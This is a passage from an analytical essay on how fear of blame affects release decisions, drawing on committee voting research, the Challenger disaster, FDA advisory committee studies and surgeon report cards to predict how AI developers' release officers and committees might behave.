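*Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) compares committees that vote in secret with committees that publish each member's vote. Members who care about their careers and vote in secret tend to vote for the outcome that the voting rule already favours. For example, they vote against reforms more often when approval requires more than a simple majority. Committees that publish votes are more likely to approve reforms, partly because a member can stand out by going against expectations.

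A release committee that keeps its votes secret and needs four approvals out of five could therefore be even stricter than the four-vote requirement alone would make it. With the right voting rule, though, a secret committee can make better decisions than an open one, so Levy does not conclude that committees should always publish their votes.

Publishing votes could make a committee less strict if its members mostly want to look talented, but stricter if they mostly fear blame. If a model does harm, journalists can use the voting record to find the members who approved it. Those members may then face almost as much blame as a lone officer would have, and they would know this when they vote.

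Publishing a committee's discussions may also discourage disagreement. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates learned that transcripts of its meetings would eventually be made public. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that its members voiced less disagreement afterwards. If committee members at an AI developer reacted the same way, the published record would make them look reassuringly united even when several had doubts.

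### One officer with advisers

Advice changes what an officer stands to lose if a release causes harm. Suppose, again with illustrative values, that the same officer would lose 0.01 from a false refusal and 9.9 from a harmful release, and consults an advisory body. If the advisers had recommended the harmful release, they would take most of the blame and the officer would lose only 0.99. If they had recommended refusal and the officer ignored them, people would call the release reckless and the officer's loss would rise to 99.

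| Advice | Officer's loss after a harmful release | Officer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Release | 0.99 | 1% |
| Refuse | 99 | 0.01% |

In the hospital example, the officer refused to release a model with a 0.6% risk. The same officer would release it if advisers recommended doing so, even if the advisers added no new evidence. If they recommended against release, the officer would release a model only if its risk were below 1 in 10,000. Advisers with no formal power can therefore come close to having a veto.

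Advice usually contains evidence too. If the advisers are right 80% of the time, their approval should lower the estimated risk from 0.6% to about 0.15%, and their objection should raise it to about 2.4%. An officer who cared only about the public would release the model after a "yes" and withhold it after a "no". The frightened officer would do the same for different reasons.

The two officers decide differently about a safer model. If the estimated risk is 0.1% beforehand, an objection raises it to about 0.4%. Release is still the right decision, but the frightened officer refuses. Stronger protection from blame can lead to the opposite error, releasing a model that should be withheld. If a favourable recommendation cut the officer's loss to 0.099, the threshold would be about 9%, and the officer would release a model with a 5% risk.

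The strictness of the whole arrangement depends on the advisers' incentives. If they, like the officer, are blamed more for approving a harmful model than for blocking a safe one, they will object to many safe models, and the officer will follow their advice. Medicines regulators have records of officials accepting or rejecting this kind of advice.

An officer can go further and let someone else decide. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put people into groups of four. One member could divide money equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to themselves and a second member and 1 each to the other two. They could also let the second member choose. One of the two people who stood to receive 1 could then pay to punish the others in the group.

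The losers mainly punished whoever chose the unfair division, so a person who left that choice to a delegate escaped much of the punishment. People also delegated far more often when the losers could punish them. Delegation did not improve the decision in this game, since the person in charge and the delegate gained equally from the unfair division.

Everyone in the experiment knew who had made the choice. At an AI developer, only colleagues may know, so delegation would probably protect a chief executive from blame better inside the company than outside it.

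### Advisers as scapegoats

An officer who chooses their own advisers can pick people who are likely to say yes. *Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many set up temporary scientific committees even though they already had public health agencies. The paper examines six countries (Italy, Poland, Sweden, Uganda, the UK and the US) and concludes that leaders used such committees to justify unpopular policies and to deflect blame if those policies failed.

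According to Koppl and colleagues, a temporary committee makes a good scapegoat because the public can easily identify it, and because its scientific status makes the government seem to be acting responsibly when it follows the committee's advice. The government also controls the committee's membership and can dissolve it, so members have little power to criticise the government in return. A permanent agency has more independence and may be harder to blame.

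Advisers can still shift the blame back to the officials they advise. Poland's prime minister created a Medical Council in November 2020. On 14 January 2022, 13 of its 17 members resigned, protesting that the government ignored their recommendations and that officials played down the importance of vaccination. A week later the prime minister replaced the council with a new one of 29 members, including economists and representatives of institutions. Koppl and colleagues consider the new council more diverse but probably less independent.

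Choosing a narrow group of advisers makes a split less likely, and a united group is easier to blame, but outside experts may attack its advice. Koppl and colleagues contrast the UK's temporary emergency group, dominated by medical scientists, with its permanent vaccination committee, which had a wider range of members and largely opposed vaccinating children under 16 against Covid-19. Government officials attended almost all of the emergency group's meetings.

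Sweden relied on its existing Public Health Agency instead. The researchers attribute this partly to a fragile coalition, whose agreement left the government little freedom over policy. The chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, was also prominent enough to defend himself, and the constitution made it difficult for ministers to overrule his agency. He could still have served as a scapegoat if Sweden's lighter restrictions had failed, so an independent adviser can also shield ministers from blame.

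These exploratory case studies don't measure how much blame the public moved from politicians to scientists. Governments may have created new committees mainly because they needed particular expertise quickly. The same facts can support either explanation. For example, President Biden might have replaced his predecessor's task force because he wanted a more compliant one, or because he wanted better advice.

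If AI developers behave like these governments, a permanent advisory body with protected members will restrain an officer more than an evaluator hired for one release would. The officer could choose a lenient evaluator to justify releasing a model, or a strict one to justify withholding it. Koppl and colleagues recommend that legislatures vet the members of government committees, and a company could similarly have its board vet the members of its advisory body.

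### The Challenger launch

Groups can also become less cautious than their most worried members, even when lives are at stake. On the evening of 27 January 1986, managers and engineers discussed whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the unusual cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. After that launch, they had found signs of hot gas leaking past a seal.

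NASA managers challenged the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. One senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without asking the engineers to vote. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

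The Rogers Commission report (1986), from the presidential investigation of the accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. The launch had already been delayed several times, so refusing again would have meant immediate and serious trouble for everyone on the call. An accident would be much worse for them, but the managers thought it unlikely.

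The way they discussed the evidence made matters worse. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that his side had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Normally, those who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. Even if objectors only had to show that an accident was more likely than not, a launch could go ahead with an accident risk of up to 50%. That threshold is right only if an accident would be no worse than a needless delay.

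The engineers couldn't meet such a standard with the evidence they presented. They showed only flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission later added the flights without damage, which made the pattern much clearer. Damage had occurred on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Nobody had shown the managers this comparison before they decided.

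One person did react to the prospect of blame with caution. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's recommendation. He told NASA that he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. But the company only needed a signature from someone, so a manager in Utah signed instead and the launch went ahead.

The engineers' advice also failed to work as a near-veto. By the time the decision reached the senior NASA officials who gave final approval, Thiokol was recommending launch. The officials didn't know that the company had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still objected, so they could not fear being blamed for ignoring the warning.

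Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, gives schedule pressure a smaller role. She argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it, and that the managers were following established procedures rather than knowingly taking a reckless risk. If she is right, a developer whose release committee feels no time pressure could still drift in the same way, by releasing one model after another with a known weakness that has not yet caused serious harm.

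### Predictions for each arrangement

The predictions below compare each arrangement with a lone officer whose threshold is 0.1% when it should be 1%. They are based on the illustrative figures and the experiments and cases above, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

| Arrangement | Predicted strictness | Condition the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with blame and the cost of refusing divided equally | Same personal threshold, with fewer mistakes of both kinds | Members have some independent evidence and don't make much less effort |
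| Majority vote, with blame shrinking more than the cost of refusing | Less strict: about 0.5% if only blame falls to a fifth | Outsiders don't single out individual members |
| One objection blocks release | Much stricter | Members vote on their own evidence and don't share the same mistakes |
| Published votes | Stricter, or less strict | Stricter if members mainly fear blame; less strict if they mainly want to look able |
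| Officer advised to release | Less strict: 1% | Advisers absorb most of the blame |
| Officer advised to refuse | Much stricter: 0.01% | The warning reaches the officer and stays on record |
| Officer who chooses the advisers | As strict or lax as the officer wants to be | The advisers depend on the officer and can't easily shift blame back |
| Officer who delegates the decision | As strict as the delegate | People know who decided and blame that person |
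| Group under schedule pressure | Much less strict | Refusing has an immediate cost, and objectors must prove danger |

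## Evidence from medicines regulators

Drug approval is the closest parallel to an AI release that researchers have measured in detail. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Agency scientists review the company's trials. For some drugs, the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. A senior official then approves or rejects the drug, and may go against the vote. This official is much like a responsible officer with an advisory body, and can err in the same two ways, by approving a useless or harmful drug or by keeping a good one from patients.

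FDA officials have better evidence than AI developers. They mostly rely on randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo or an existing treatment. A developer can't randomly assign access to a model among everyone who might use or misuse it, from hospitals to criminals, and compare the results. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it.

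The incentives of FDA officials and AI executives differ even more. The FDA is a public agency that earns nothing from drug sales, so it loses no revenue when it refuses to approve a drug. An AI developer's chief executive has the roles of both regulator and drug company, deciding whether to release a product that the company would earn money from. Even if FDA officials turned out to be over-cautious, AI executives could still be too lax.

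### Whether regulators fear approval more than delay

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) reported that companies launched more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He found little evidence that the decline was mainly in ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

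Critics disputed both halves of this calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs companies produced for a given amount of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s, so American regulation probably explains only part of the decline. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged Peltzman's use of doctors' and patients' buying behavior to measure consumers' gains and losses. Buyers seem to have been poor judges of what worked, since the FDA's review of drugs it had approved before the law had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984.

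Peltzman's figures are also weak evidence that officials acted out of fear, because a strict law would reduce the number of new drugs even if the officials applying it had no concern for their careers. Officials' own statements are better evidence of their motives. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, complained in 1974 that he couldn't find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

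Refusing a drug can bring credit, though, if people can see what the refusal prevented. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up thalidomide, received a medal from President Kennedy in 1962. She became famous because the drug had gone on sale in other countries, where people could see the harm. An AI officer could likewise get credit for withholding a model if a rival released a similar one and it caused a disaster.

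In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority depends on its reputation with several audiences, including scientists, politicians, companies and patients. Officials are therefore most cautious when approving a harmful drug would badly damage that reputation. But some of those audiences punish delay. Carpenter also found that between 1977 and 2000 the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with more media coverage and better-funded patient groups. In the terms used for the release officer, organised patients raise b, the decider's loss from a false refusal.

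Faster decisions can also cause harm. A 1992 law gave the FDA more money from drug companies and set deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. Officials seem to have feared more than harmful approvals, or they would have let the deadlines pass.

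Researchers have tested these ideas less than the political arguments about the FDA might suggest. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 relevant studies published since 1990. Ten mainly measured how fast the FDA decided rather than what it decided, and Carpenter led five. None tested whether lobbying by members of Congress or pressure from the administration changes approval decisions.

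One of the 15 studies interviewed 13 senior regulators at the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). They described the FDA as more willing than the EMA to take risks for speed, and more open to patients and companies. People at both agencies can expect blame for a harmful drug, so the prospect of blame alone doesn't determine how cautious a regulator will be. It's reasonable to expect AI developers to differ in the same way, depending on whom their decision-makers listen to.

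Carpenter's theory also makes caution harder to criticise. An agency needs the public's trust to protect patients, so an official who guards the agency's reputation may be serving patients as well as colleagues, and isn't necessarily making a defensive decision.

### The error rates that would harm patients least

To show that a regulator is over-cautious, someone has to work out how cautious it should be. By convention, a drug trial should have at most a 2.5% chance of making an ineffective drug look effective. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the limit that would do patients the least harm overall for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

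An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. They assumed that a drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and that before the trial the two are equally likely. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). This figure comes from national data on the harm that medical treatment causes. Rejecting a drug that works leaves each patient with the disease, which costs

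(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

Years lived with disability count more when symptoms are worse. This harm is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the harm of a useless drug, but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat.

A bigger trial makes both mistakes less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait longer for one that may work. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the combination of trial size and error rate with the least expected harm.

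| Disease | Cost of rejecting a drug that works | Best number of patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.06% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.32% |
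| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is stricter than the best value for 20 of the 25 diseases and laxer for the other five, including breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The published version reaches the same conclusion with slightly different figures. It puts the best value at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These percentages measure how often useless drugs pass the trial, not how likely a particular drug is to be useless, so they are not release thresholds. A regulator should approve a drug if p, the probability that it is useless, is below B/(B + H), where B is the harm from rejecting a drug that works and H is the harm from approving one that doesn't. For pancreatic cancer, B is 0.71 and H is 0.07, which gives a threshold of about 91%, so a regulator should approve a drug even if it has a 90% chance of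 being useless after the trial. For prostate cancer, B is 0.05 and H is again 0.07, so the threshold is about 42%.

Both thresholds are far above the 1% in the earlier AI examples, where H was 99 times B. The worst outcome in this model is that patients take a useless drug with ordinary side effects, so it doesn't account for a drug like thalidomide. Including one would raise H and lower the optimal error rate.

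The assumption that half of all drugs work matters too. If only one in five did, the case for leniency would be four times weaker, and the best error rate for pancreatic cancer would fall well below 28%. Leniency might itself lower the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test drugs that probably don't.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that FDA officials are afraid of blame. Such fear could explain why the standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer, but not why it is too lax for diabetes. Convention explains both more simply. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that drug researchers borrowed the usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has quite different consequences. An AI developer that applied one threshold to every model could likewise be too strict with some and too lax with others, even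 if no one in the company was over-cautious.

### How often officials follow their advisers

Two large studies compared advisory committees' votes with the FDA's decisions and seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers when the two disagreed. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and concluded that the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

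The findings contradict each other mostly because the studies measured the FDA's actions over different periods. Zhang and her colleagues counted what the FDA had done within a year of each vote. Daval and colleagues also checked after a year, but based their main conclusion on what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022, up to 12 years after the vote.

| | Zhang, Schwartz and Ross | Daval and colleagues, after one year | Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 |
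|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 376 on new products, new uses and safety | 215 on new drugs | 207 on new drugs |
| Agreement | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| FDA stricter than advisers | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| FDA laxer than advisers | 21 | 8 | 20 |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 73% of the disagreements that Daval and colleagues counted, almost the same as the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA later approved more drugs, including some that its advisers had opposed. Each later approval removed a disagreement if the advisers had supported the drug and added one if they had opposed it. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports the same change over time in the earlier study, where 29 of the 48 new products that the FDA had held back against advice later won approval.

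Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after advisers voted "yes" and 700 days after they voted "no". A company can run another trial in 700 days, so an official who approved a drug after a "no" vote didn't necessarily ignore the advisers. Because the FDA held a second vote on only eight drugs, in most cases the advisers never said whether new evidence had changed their minds.

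The one-year figures are better evidence of how officials treat advice, but counting disagreements exaggerates their strictness. Advisers voted for 149 new drugs and against 66, so officials had more than twice as many chances to be stricter than their advisers as to be laxer. Officials had not approved 15% of the drugs that advisers supported and had approved 12% of those that advisers opposed. An officer who feared blame would go against a "yes" much more readily than a "no". The difference between 15% and 12% is small, and some of the unapproved drugs may have been waiting for paperwork or a factory inspection.

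Fear of approving harmful drugs is an even poorer explanation for decisions about drugs already on the market. Brennan reports that in 27 of the meetings in the earlier study, advisers considered safety measures such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA disagreed with them in 13 cases, and in 12 of those it was laxer, meaning it hadn't taken the recommended step within a year. An agency that mainly feared harm from drugs would have issued the warnings quickly. The pattern looks more like reluctance to admit that an earlier approval was too generous, or reluctance to act at all, which resembles omission bias. Daval and colleagues looked at safety votes over a longer period and found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26, so it may often have been slow rather than unwilling.

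Zhang and her colleagues also found that officials were no more or less likely to follow advice when a product had received media coverage. If officials used advice mainly as cover against blame, they would presumably have followed it more often for products in the news. Officials did disagree more often with divided committees than with united ones. This could happen whether they used advice as cover or as evidence, because a split vote is weaker as both.

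High agreement doesn't prove that officials obey their advisers, because both see much the same trial results and may reach the same conclusion on their own. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organise a meeting in a way that favours the decision it already wants. According to Forrest and colleagues, only one of their 15 studies was designed to estimate the votes' influence. It found that drugs with a larger share of favourable votes were more likely to win approval, and won it sooner, but it was also an observational study of past decisions.

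The wording of a question can also affect the result. In 2019 the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether to delay a decision on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. They voted 8 to 5 to wait, but the FDA approved the drug anyway. Both studies count such a vote as a plain "no", and Zhang told Brennan that her study would miss members who hesitated over their votes. For the same reason, *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* searched 14 years of transcripts for members who said they had struggled to choose.

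The FDA tends to consult advisory committees about drugs that are unusual or controversial. More than half of the new drugs it approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with only 6% in 2021. The rates of agreement between the FDA and its advisers therefore describe a shrinking set of harder cases, and officials may decide quite differently without an outside vote. Nobody has randomly assigned votes or blame to officials, so to measure the effect of a warning, a researcher would need to compare two equally good drugs, one that advisers backed and one that they rejected. But the drugs that advisers reject are usually worse.

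### Officials who overruled a "no"

An official who approves a medicine against advice will probably be blamed far more if the decision goes wrong, so such approvals are probably rare. Three well-known approvals show what happened to officials who took that risk.

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The main trial had only 12 patients, and both the advisory committee and the agency's own reviewers thought the evidence too weak. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Forrest and colleagues note that she had cited concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. Ellis Unger, one of her senior reviewers, appealed, but the commissioner let her decision stand. Woodcock kept her post and became acting FDA commissioner in 2021.

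Later that year the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. One of its two main trials had succeeded and the other had failed. The FDA had asked its advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. More people shared responsibility this time. Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, had supported the drug, and two of his superiors, Peter Stein and Patrizia Cavazzoni, backed an accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit, here a reduction of protein deposits in the brain.

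Three advisers resigned in protest. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, so that study isn't fully independent of the dispute. A congressional inquiry criticised the FDA for an "atypical" review and for working too closely with the manufacturer. Dunn left the agency in early 2023, and Cavazzoni headed the drug centre until January 2025. Neither the inquiry nor the agency publicly punished any of these officials for the decision.

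The third case involved Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 8 to 6 in favour of it, but the agency's reviewers opposed approval. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the reviewers and allowed its use in children aged four and five. In 2024 he overruled them again and extended the approval to most older patients, although a larger trial had missed its main goal. Two boys who had received the treatment died of liver failure in 2025, and the FDA later restricted it to patients who can still walk.

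Marks resigned under pressure in March 2025, before the second death became public. In his resignation letter, he blamed a conflict over vaccines with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. His case is also a less direct test of the prediction than the others, because the first time, the advisers voted in his favor and only his staff opposed him.

None of these officials is known to have lost a post because of the approval. This suggests that the personal consequences of overriding a "no" can be milder than in the illustrative figures for the release officer, at least when patients have a serious disease and few treatments. Families had campaigned hard for both Duchenne treatments, so officials would also have been blamed for refusing them. But officials who expected severe punishment would have followed the advice and so wouldn't be on this list. The three who are on it may have been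 senior or confident enough to have little to fear.

The cases also show that an override may damage the agency more than the official. Forrest and colleagues link such controversies to a decline in public trust in the FDA. Similarly, an AI executive who released a model against advice might keep their job, while the company's other safety claims became harder to believe.

### Fewer committees and more turnover

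FDA drug advisory committees now meet less often, so officials have less advice to follow or ignore. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They suggest that the FDA may have become more selective, wanted to save time and money, or relied more on its own reviews. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024.

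The FDA went against its advisers in three of the seven cases, approving two drugs they had opposed and rejecting one they had supported. The bank estimated the usual rate of disagreement at 16%. If that rate still applied, three or more disagreements in seven cases would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so a single year is weak evidence that officials have become bolder.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending advisory committee meetings about individual drugs, which he called redundant and a great deal of work. He partly withdrew the remark and resigned in November over an unrelated matter. No advisory committee met to discuss a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. In Manalac's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, a regulatory consultant, Steven Grossman, criticises the agency for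 deciding by "fiat" in the meantime. Another consultant, Kristina Capiak, points to staff shortages, frequent changes of leadership and stricter rules on advisers' ties to industry.

An official who approves a harmful drug without consulting an advisory committee has no favourable vote to cite in defence, but critics have no public warning to cite either. Officials who expect the advisers to object therefore have a reason not to consult them. Forrest and colleagues raise the possibility that the FDA limits outside scrutiny on purpose, but they don't claim to have shown it. An AI company's leaders have the same option if the company's rules let them choose when to consult an advisory group.

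Committees have since returned for some disputed products. In July 2026 a panel considered peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments for injuries and ageing. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four of them despite a lack of good evidence that they are safe or effective, and calls this a victory for Kennedy's agenda. Agency staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest the week before, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The episode resembles the prediction that leaders who choose their own advisers will get the advice they want, although a completely obedient panel would not have split so closely.

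Another panel gave a negative verdict that autumn on Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne, which the FDA had already rejected once (BioSpace, *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*). The FDA refused it again on 20 November, according to Heffernan's *KXCO Three for Three on FDA Decisions*, a promotional article for investors. If that is correct, officials followed a negative verdict on a treatment for the same disease for which Woodcock and Marks had overruled one.

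The people making these decisions have changed quickly. By April 2026 the drug centre had its fifth head in 16 months, and Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks, was about to leave. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in the spring. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Kennedy named Brenner as the next temporary leader on 30 November, and that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends.

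High turnover probably makes officials less afraid of approving a harmful drug. Rare side effects can take years to appear, and by then an official who served for a few months may be working elsewhere. But patients and companies complain about a refusal within days. If an AI model's harms emerged slowly, an officer at its developer who expected to change jobs soon would face the same imbalance and have less personal reason to be strict.

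## Evidence from professions where a named person answers for harm

None of the FDA officials who overruled their advisers is known to have lost a job over it. Surgeons, social workers and bankers may have more to fear, because a regulator or a newspaper can connect a death or a bank's collapse to a named individual. Researchers know most about doctors, because they could compare similar patients whose doctors faced different consequences. For social workers they mainly have counts from before and after a scandal, and for bankers and security chiefs they mostly have self-reports.

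### Surgeons with published death rates

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Supporters expected these report cards to help patients find good surgeons and to push the others to improve.

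A surgeon can also lower their published death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 12% die. On average, 3 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the sick patients, the published rate falls from 3% to 2%. But if 20% of those patients die without surgery, average deaths among all 100 rise from 3 to 3.8.

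Both states tried to prevent this by adjusting the rates for how sick each surgeon's patients were. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues explain in *Is More Information Better?* (2002) why that may not be enough. Doctors can see things that aren't in the data, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A weak surgeon can also make it harder to tell them apart from better ones by taking easy cases, where skill matters less. Even a perfect adjustment would not remove the effect of luck. If a surgeon operates on 100 patients who each have a 3% risk of dying, there is about an 8% chance that six or more will die, at least twice as many as expected. Surgeons who fear being ranked at the bottom more than they value being ranked at the top will therefore avoid patients whose results are hard to predict.

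To test this, Dranove and colleagues used the Medicare records of older Americans from 1987 to 1994. They studied all patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as all those who had a bypass, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but hospitals have little choice about which heart attack patients arrive. They measured how sick patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year, and compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

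| Average cost of hospital care in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, three neighbouring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

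The average heart attack patient became sicker at about the same rate everywhere, but the average bypass patient in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the average bypass patient was about 4% to 5% less sick by this measure because of report cards.

Part of the change came from better matching of patients to hospitals. In the two states, bypass patients at teaching hospitals stayed about as sick as before, while those at other hospitals were about a sixth healthier than earlier patients. Teaching hospitals also began to treat sicker heart attack patients. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult surgery, as the researchers assumed, report cards were supposed to produce this kind of matching.

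Surgeons also seem to have refused some sick patients, though the evidence depends on which states are compared. When states with report cards are compared with all other states, a sicker heart attack patient's chance of a bypass hardly changed, and surgeons did the extra operations on healthier people. When they are compared with only the neighbouring states, a sicker patient's chance fell by about 1 percentage point, on a base of about 9%. Sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. The report cards didn't cover angioplasty, so hospitals may have become warier of risky procedures in general.

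These changes hurt the sickest patients. Report cards raised their readmission rate for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points, on a base of 5.5%. In one version of the analysis their death rate also rose by 0.8 points, but in another the increase wasn't statistically significant. Healthier patients had more bypasses, which raised costs but left them no better off.

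Earlier researchers had called New York's report cards a success because fewer bypass patients died. Dranove and colleagues also found that, among bypass patients alone, the death rate within a year had fallen by about 1 percentage point, but they attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people. An AI developer that judged its release officers by incidents per released model could make the same mistake, since an officer can improve that figure by withholding every difficult model.

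The study is limited to at most the first four years of report cards, and surgeons may have improved or retired later. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that New York and Pennsylvania were already following a different trend before report cards began, the effects on treatment mostly disappeared but the worse outcomes remained. They point out that such a trend is hard to separate from the effect of the report cards, but the result still leaves some doubt about whether the refused operations caused the harm.

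#### Naming the surgeon or the hospital

New York's report cards named only hospitals in 1991 and added surgeons in 1993, which provides weak evidence about whether it matters who is named. Dranove and colleagues ran their analysis twice, treating each year in turn as the date the report cards took effect. Bypass patients became 3.9% less sick using the 1991 date and 5.3% less sick using the 1993 date. Surgeons may have become choosier about patients once they were named, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and they may also have just needed time to react.

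California has published results for hospitals and surgeons. One study in the review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that the death rate after bypass surgery there fell from 2.90% in 2003 to 2.22% in 2006, while the number of operations fell by almost 27%. The study had no comparison state, and American surgeons were already doing fewer bypasses as other treatments spread, so it can't show whether the death rate fell because surgery improved or because surgeons became more selective about whom they operated on.

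It seems to matter more whether anyone outside the profession sees the results. A 2012 Healthcare Economist blog post, *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality*, draws on work by Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 study by Chen and Meinecke. It concludes that report cards change both quality and the choice of patients only when the public can read them.

### Cardiologists and heart attack patients

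Several states later published death rates for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the modern form of angioplasty, in which the doctor usually leaves a small metal tube in the artery to keep it open. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) summarises a study by Karen Joynt and colleagues that tested the effect of publishing these rates. They compared 49,660 Medicare patients who had heart attacks in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with 48,142 in seven nearby states that did not publish them.

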